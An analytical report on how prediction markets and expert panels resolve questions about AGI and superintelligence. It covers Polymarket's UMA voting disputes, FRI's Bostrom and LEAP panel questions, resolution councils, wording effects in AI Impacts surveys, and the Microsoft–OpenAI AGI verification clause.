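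The case for No relied partly on the outfit's unconventional style and partly on precedent. Zelenskyy had worn similar clothes to a meeting in Rome in May with US Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and The Defiant reported that UMA had ruled that the Rome outfit was not a suit. On July 1, Polymarket added that "a consensus of credible reporting" had not confirmed that Zelenskyy had worn a suit.

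Traders disputed the answer three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of votes for each option:

| Dispute | Too Early ("no suit yet") | Yes | No | 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 92.74% | 7.26% | – | – |
| June 30 | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% | – |
| July 4 | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

The market resolved No on July 8, after the deadline had passed without a more conventional outfit. Voters had effectively decided in the first two rounds that the summit outfit wasn't a suit, since otherwise it wouldn't have been too early to answer Yes.

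404 Media wrote that more than $160 million was riding on the decision, and the market's final trading volume was $242 million. Volume overstates how much people could lose, because it counts a share again each time someone trades it, but it does show how important the dispute became. Volume stood at $58 million when The Defiant reported on the market after the second dispute, so about three-quarters of the trading came later. By then traders had seen the clothes and were mostly betting on how UMA would vote.

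The photographs couldn't settle the matter because the rule didn't define "suit". One person might require only a matching jacket and trousers, while another might expect conventional lapels and a tie. The rule also didn't say whose opinion mattered. If the answer depended on journalists' choice of words, 50 articles were strong evidence for Yes. But if journalists only had to confirm what he wore, the voters could accept every article and still decide it wasn't a suit.

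The 93% majority is a share of tokens, not people, so it may not mean the answer was clear. The penalty also gives voters a reason to vote with the expected majority. Someone who thought the outfit was a suit, but expected most others to vote No, would expect to lose money by voting honestly. After the May ruling, voters had a good idea of how others would vote.

Some traders suspected manipulation. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes one who called the result the biggest scam in Polymarket's history and accused large token holders of manipulating it. The vote on its own is weak evidence of manipulation, since honest voters who followed the precedent would also have chosen No.

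### Other disputes over wording

In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market on peace with Iran also disputed whether an interim agreement met the market's requirement for a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Another dispute was about whom an agreement covered. Garrick Wilhelm, a new trader from British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah wouldn't reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. Wilhelm read the rules carefully and concluded that this didn't count, but 87% of UMA's votes were for counting it, and he lost.

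The closest parallel to a market on superintelligence may be one on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale on June 1, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the date of the sale should decide the answer. Polymarket held that no company statement, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed the sale within the market's time frame. While UMA was still voting, the price of Yes fell below one cent.

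An AI laboratory could create the same problem by announcing a system late. RemNi's Manifold markets at least settle that case, but under a Polymarket rule based only on whether superintelligence "exists" by a certain date, traders would be left to argue about a system that existed in time but was unknown outside the laboratory.

### Can voters decide their own bets?

UMA's rules allow token holders to vote on markets in which they have money at stake. Using blockchain records, The Wall Street Journal directly linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It found that in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

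The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. If those wallets hold just over 50% of the votes and all vote the same way, they need only about 30% of the remaining votes to reach the 65% threshold, and no other answer can reach it.

These figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not that they often change the result. A voter with a stake may hold very few tokens or vote against their own bet. Conflicts may also be more common than the figures show, because the Journal could count only those it could trace, and a person can use several wallets.

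Crypto Valley Journal alleges that in March 2025 a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. This was apparently the market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, which Protos says wrongly resolved Yes. Under a simple majority, a holder with 25% of the votes needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win. The 65% threshold raises that share to 53%, which makes it considerably harder for one person to decide a market but doesn't help much if several large holders have made the same bet.

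The penalty for voting with the minority may not deter someone with a large bet. Suppose a voter believes the right answer is No but has 100,000 Yes shares, which will pay $100,000 if the market resolves Yes. If the penalty is $1,000, she should expect to profit from voting Yes if her vote raises the chance of that result by more than one percentage point. Usually only someone with many voting tokens could have that much influence.

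Large holders also have a reason to vote honestly, because their tokens could lose value if traders stop trusting UMA. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of their bet relative to their token holdings.

James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. The Journal's findings come from voting and trading records, so losing traders' motive to complain doesn't explain them.

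A voter known as Scout, who acknowledged that he routinely bet on disputed markets while voting on them, offered a different defence. He argued that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, whereas people like him have a reason to study a dispute carefully. Scout sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that lets token holders pool their votes and accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. UMA.rocks fired him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

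Traders probably do more research, but a trader who already has a position has a reason to look for evidence that supports it, so the extra research may only produce better arguments for their side. A paid arbiter who isn't allowed to bet would have a reason to study the dispute without wanting a particular result.

### How Kalshi's approach differs

Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, reviews contested outcomes itself, so a trader who loses at least knows which company made the decision. UMA's voters, most of whom are anonymous, decide disputes on Polymarket, and Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve.

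Polymarket used to work more like Kalshi. Its own staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company settled CFTC allegations that it had violated US rules. It began using UMA around the same time. According to Mint, relying on a diffuse group of token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks Polymarket should take back responsibility for disputes.

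Kalshi's approach avoids a vote by anonymous traders, but it gives the decision to a company with its own commercial interests. It also doesn't clarify vague wording. If Kalshi had listed the suit market with the same rule, its staff would still have had to decide what a suit is, although they could have asked a tailor and wouldn't have risked a penalty for disagreeing with other voters.

### A vote on "generally superhuman" AI

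Suppose Polymarket asks, "Will a generally superhuman AI exist by December 31, 2030?" The rule requires one AI system to outperform the best human specialists in most fields, and relies on a consensus of credible reporting. In November 2030, a company releases a system that it says meets this standard. Someone proposes Yes, and other traders dispute it twice. Token holders could check some of the facts, but they would also have to use judgement on every part of the rule.

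| Part of the rule | What voters could check | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | What the company released and when | Whether several models behind one interface are one system |
| Outperform | Published scores, costs and test conditions | Whether the comparison was fair and the margin large enough |
| The best human specialists | Who took part in the tests | Whether those people were the best in their fields |
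| Most fields | Which fields the testers covered | Which fields count, and whether surgery counts the same as chess |
| Credible reporting | What each news outlet published | Whether the articles amount to a consensus |

In the suit market, voters could see all the relevant evidence in a few photographs. In a market on superintelligence, they would see only a sample of the system's abilities, mostly from tests chosen by its developer. They would have 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence and about two days to vote. That might be long enough to read the developer's report, but not to run a medical trial or have independent mathematicians check a long proof.

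Voters who thought the evidence was incomplete could choose "Too Early", and the market would stay open. This would be sensible in November, when better tests might still arrive before the deadline. It would be much harder to justify in January, because the market resolves on whether the system existed by December 31. But if voters chose No in January and a trial published in March showed that the system had been superhuman before the deadline, their decision would look like a mistake.

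Token holders could also choose 50-50 on the grounds that nobody knows the answer. A trader who had paid five cents per Yes share would then receive 50 cents, ten times as much, without having to convince anyone that the AI was superhuman. A large token holder with many such shares would have a good reason to argue that the evidence was unclear.

Precedent would be less useful for a question about superintelligence than it was for Zelenskyy's suit, because his outfits in May and June were nearly alike, while an AI released two years after another could be far more capable. Still, if voters had rejected a similar claim in 2028, those who feared the penalty might vote No again in 2030, since that would be the easiest answer to predict.

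Polymarket could clarify the rule before the vote, but once there is a real system to judge, even a modest clarification could decide the result. If the system is superhuman at all office work but can't control a robot, a ruling that "fields" means only intellectual work would make a Yes much more likely. Settling such points before trading begins would be fairer. The rule could also name an independent panel to assess the system, so that token holders would only have to check the panel's conclusion.

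## Experts as judges: named authorities, survey panels and the Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When a question names an expert as the judge, people who have bet on the answer don't get to decide it, but forecasters have to predict the expert's opinion as well as the technology. Organizers have tried using one philosopher, small councils and a panel of several hundred people as judges. Microsoft and OpenAI once included an expert panel in a contract.

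### Waiting for Nick Bostrom

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts. One question measured the arrival of AGI by the word of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition of superintelligence RemNi's Manifold markets closely follow. The results list it as the "Probability of Bostrom affirming AGI" by three dates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

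| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among the experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Relying on Bostrom avoids many of the problems with tests. He doesn't need a list of tasks that could become outdated, and he can consider evidence that nobody foresaw in 2022. A resolver only has to find a statement by him.

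But Bostrom may not live long enough to judge whether AGI exists. He turns 77 in 2050 and would turn 127 in 2100, five years older than anyone whose age researchers have verified. The superforecasters gave a 54% probability that he would affirm AGI's existence between those two dates. If they spread that probability evenly, half of it falls after his 102nd birthday. Some may have expected AI to extend his life, but it seems more likely that they treated his name as shorthand for "a sensible expert agrees that AGI exists". If so, they forecast a different event from the one in the title.

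Bostrom could also change his standard. People often stop being impressed by an ability once machines have had it for a few years, and he has been writing about AI since the 1990s, which has given him plenty of time to revise his views. Or he could stay silent, perhaps because he thinks the term has become useless or worries about how governments would react to his endorsement. Silence counts as a no, because the question requires him to affirm that AGI exists. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance that Bostrom will be dead or unwilling to comment. Assuming he would never affirm it wrongly, her forecast for the question should be 30%.

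The same tournament had a more conventional question about "advanced AI", with four tests similar to those on Metaculus, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median date for passing them was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Linear interpolation between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives an even chance of Bostrom's affirmation by about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. These dates are 17 and 10 years later, which makes sense if forecasters expected Bostrom to require more than passing the four tests, or allowed for the chance that he would die or stay silent.

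Another comparison suggests the opposite. After the tournament, FRI asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a 21% chance that he would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, even though that deadline was twenty years sooner. They may have thought he would accept something well short of full substitution. But the later survey offered no reward for accuracy, and participants answered it without discussing it in teams, so some of the difference may be due to carelessness.

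When Yudkowsky and Christiano judged the Math Olympiad bet, they had an official medal threshold to work with, whereas Bostrom would have only his own sense of what "AGI" means.

### Resolution councils

A group of judges is less vulnerable to one person's death or change of mind. Arb, a research consultancy that Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech founded in 2021 (EA Forum, *Arb*), helped develop the idea of a "resolution council". Yagudin and Leech worked with David Mathers and Nuño Sempere on Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list for the funder Open Philanthropy. Many of its questions resolve by the council's best estimate because no objective source exists.

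One question is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would have to estimate it in good faith. For another question, the council must judge whether anyone has demonstrated machinery that can position individual atoms precisely without a water medium.

According to the list, a council "defeats the point a bit" for a question about the risk of extinction from training a much larger model, since its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. A council is most useful when evidence has emerged that the forecasters lacked. In 2032, for example, it could use years of records to help decide whether a system released in 2030 had been superhuman, but it would have no such advantage in judging how likely that system had been to cause a disaster that never happened.

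An earlier project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, had a detailed procedure. The group Parallel Forecast set it up in 2019 as a service for any forecasting platform:

- **Membership:** at least five people at first and perhaps 20 later, from different organizations and branches of AI, with technical training at least at the level of a PhD student.
- **Requests:** a platform submitted the exact wording, a deadline for the verdict and the name of a contact person. Forecasters were supposed to know the same wording. Parallel replied within a week about whether the council could take the request.
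- **Verdicts:** members met about once a quarter, read a briefing and decided yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons.
- **Cost:** each batch of questions would take a member one hour to review, two hours to settle and an estimated two to six hours of overhead, in return for a symbolic fee.

Five members would therefore spend a total of 25 to 45 hours on each batch, or 100 to 180 hours a year. At $200 an hour, their time would be worth $20,000 to $36,000. That is cheap for a platform with dozens of hard questions, but each question would get very little attention, so a claim of superintelligence would need its own budget. If a batch held ten questions, two hours would allow 12 minutes per verdict, less than a Metaculus administrator may spend on an ordinary question.

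Voting helps if members make independent mistakes. If each has an 80% chance of judging a question correctly, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. But members with little time will probably rely on the briefing. If it omits an important trial, all five could make the same mistake, so whoever writes the briefing may have more influence than any member.

A council can also rule on tests that nobody has run. The organizers' example was a program that learns superhuman Othello by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero method could very plausibly have produced one, but apparently nobody had bothered to build it. Similarly, a council could decide that a 2026 model would explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge if someone paid for the run. The answer would then better reflect what AI can do, but it would rest on a prediction instead of a test result.

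Metaculus's Resolution Councils use a version of the same idea. Their members choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria, so they have more freedom than a resolver who must confirm that every condition is met. The three-person vote in Metaculus's weak AGI question is similar, but applies only to contested claims.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) explains why question writers turn to such arrangements. Yagudin knew of at least five ways to operationalize "human-level AGI", and writing a precise definition takes a lot of effort. Sempere also considers combining several overlapping questions into an index, an approach from a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. No single judge or test would then decide everything, but an index takes more resources to run, forecasters may find near-identical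 questions dull, and its author still has to decide how much weight each question gets.

### When most of a panel agrees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) returned to the problem in 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens.

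FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies several points that casens's superintelligence question leaves open. It compares the AI with people as they performed in 2025, so later improvements in human skill don't raise the standard. The cost limit excludes a system that would charge more than $300 for work that a $60-an-hour accountant does in an hour. The tasks are non-physical, so the AI doesn't need robots.

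An AI fails to meet the definition if it falls short in a single occupation. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and analysts would fail if it couldn't do 90% of a diplomat's non-physical work. But an AI could meet the definition even if about one professional in ten were still better than it at every task, so the standard is far below superintelligence.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

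The 2050 date assumes that the panel eventually agrees, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which is reached around 2057 if we interpolate linearly between the published figures. These results are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

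A footnote in FRI's post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". An AI that beat 95% of accountants but lost to the best could meet only the main definition, and one that beat everyone at ten times the cost of human labour could meet only the footnote's. The footnote may be left over from another version of the question, but a future panelist who read only the footnote would judge by the wrong standard.

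The outcome also depends on who counts as a panelist. LEAP has surveyed about 1,400 members of the public, who generally expect slower progress and would far outnumber the experts and superforecasters if they were counted. In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts. Even if only experts count, most of today's members will probably have left by 2050, so respondents are forecasting the views of people FRI hasn't yet recruited.

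The panel may also react slowly. The median expert forecast that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. One benchmark doesn't prove that the 2050 date is too late, but it is a reason not to treat that date as a cautious upper limit.

Panel opinion is also easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, LEAP's experts estimated what share of panelists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. FRI initially presented these estimates as probabilities. After titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose one of the descriptions.

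The distinction matters because two forecasters can give the same answer for different reasons. One might be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid progress". The other might see a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that every panelist chooses it. Only the second forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because it has a yes-or-no answer, which depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree.

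Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* resolves to a year when a reputable survey finds that at least 51% of active, published AI researchers agree. The title refers to "superintelligent, fairly general AI", but the description requires only that the AI surpass "majority human intellect in most or all fields". One trader objected that this was the usual definition of AGI. The description later refers to a survey on "the existence of AGI", so a survey that asked only whether AGI exists could settle a market on superintelligence.

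### Every task or every occupation

A panel's answer can also change with the wording, even when two questions mean the same thing. In the survey after its 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants about "transformative AI" by 2070. It defined the term as any scenario in which one year's world GDP is more than 15% above the highest previous year's. It also asked, without mentioning AI, whether GDP would ever rise that much in a year by 2100. Hadshar notes that the two definitions correspond.

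| Wording | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transformative AI", defined by GDP | 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| The same rise in GDP | 2100 | 3% | 10% |

Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so each person's answer to the second question should be at least as high as their answer to the first. Yet the median fell in both groups, with 78 superforecasters and 58 experts answering each question. People probably imagined how such growth could happen when they read "transformative AI", but thought of ordinary economic history when the question mentioned only GDP.

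The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and used two descriptions of a world in which machines surpass human workers:

- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour:** every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

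The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was wider in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164.

Researchers find this puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than she can, they can do her job. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and possibly earlier, since people also do tasks that aren't part of any job. Respondents to both questions were instructed to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that came simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. Slow adoption and a preference for human workers shouldn't, then, explain the difference.

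AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents, so nobody saw both and could notice the conflict. The conflict is unlikely to be due to chance, because many people responded and the same pattern appeared in successive surveys. Question order may have contributed, since respondents considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before estimating when all occupations would be automatable. Thinking about surgery may bring other difficult jobs to mind, whereas "every task" may suggest the short, well-defined problems that AI researchers use as benchmarks.

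The gap is much smaller for early dates, at ten years. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The two groups disagree far more about how long the last obstacles could take.

Researchers may still be able to forecast AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier expert survey on 32 specific milestones and concluded that the experts had the overall pace of progress about right. Even for these milestones, the article calls it hard and subjective to establish when AI first achieved something. Still, narrow milestones gave the respondents a similar idea of what they were forecasting, which "every occupation" may not.

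The same effect could change a panel's verdict on an existing system. Suppose that in 2035 FRI asks half its panel whether AI can do every non-physical task better than most professionals, and the other half whether it can do every non-physical occupation. If the wording has the same effect as in 2023, a large majority might agree in the first group but not in the second, even though both are judging the same AI. FRI's definition uses both "occupation" and "tasks", so it is hard to predict which of the two its panelists would have in mind.

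### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For a few years, the definition of AGI also affected how Microsoft and OpenAI divided money and technology. Under their earlier terms, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights covered only technology from before that point. OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had reached AGI.

The companies announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several terms depended on AGI or on the panel's verdict:

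| What Microsoft had | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models | Until AGI |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |

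OpenAI could expect to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. Extending Microsoft's rights to models through 2032 lowered the stakes, because a declaration could no longer cut it off from OpenAI's best systems. Far more money still depended on the panel's judgement than on the judgements of Bostrom or FRI's respondents.

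In their announcement, the companies described the panel only as independent and made up of experts. They didn't name the members or explain who would choose them, how many there would be, what evidence they would see or whether their decision had to be unanimous. They also didn't define AGI. A panel of economists might have judged a system by its effects on employment, and a panel of computer scientists by its performance on unfamiliar problems.

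The Information reported in December 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies had defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check whether OpenAI had earned that sum, but judging whether a system was "able to generate" it would still require a forecast of future sales. Profit is also an unreliable proxy for generality. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needed, while a general system might earn little because competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

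The panel would have given forecasters a check on OpenAI's announcements. Unlike the announcement markets, a market on verification would have required both a declaration and the panel's agreement. A forecaster who gave a declaration before 2030 a 30% chance, and verification a 50% chance if that happened, should have priced the verification market at 15%.

That market would still have resolved No if OpenAI had made no declaration, because the panel would have had nothing to verify. Forecasters would also have needed the companies to publish the panel's verdict, and the companies might have preferred to settle a dispute about their contract in private.

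OpenAI did not formally declare AGI while the arrangement was in force. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026, about six months after announcing the panel. After that, a panel's verdict could no longer end Microsoft's revenue share or its access to research. Brockman was describing the changed agreement when he told reporters in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

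Suppose someone had written a question in November 2025 asking whether the panel would verify AGI before 2030. Once the companies removed the panel clause, the writer would have had to decide how to resolve the question. If no panel ever ruled, "No" would be correct on a literal reading. But if the question was meant to forecast the technology, annulment would be fairer, because the companies had removed its source of evidence. The writer could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence to the criteria that named a substitute panel or specified "No" if the clause disappeared.
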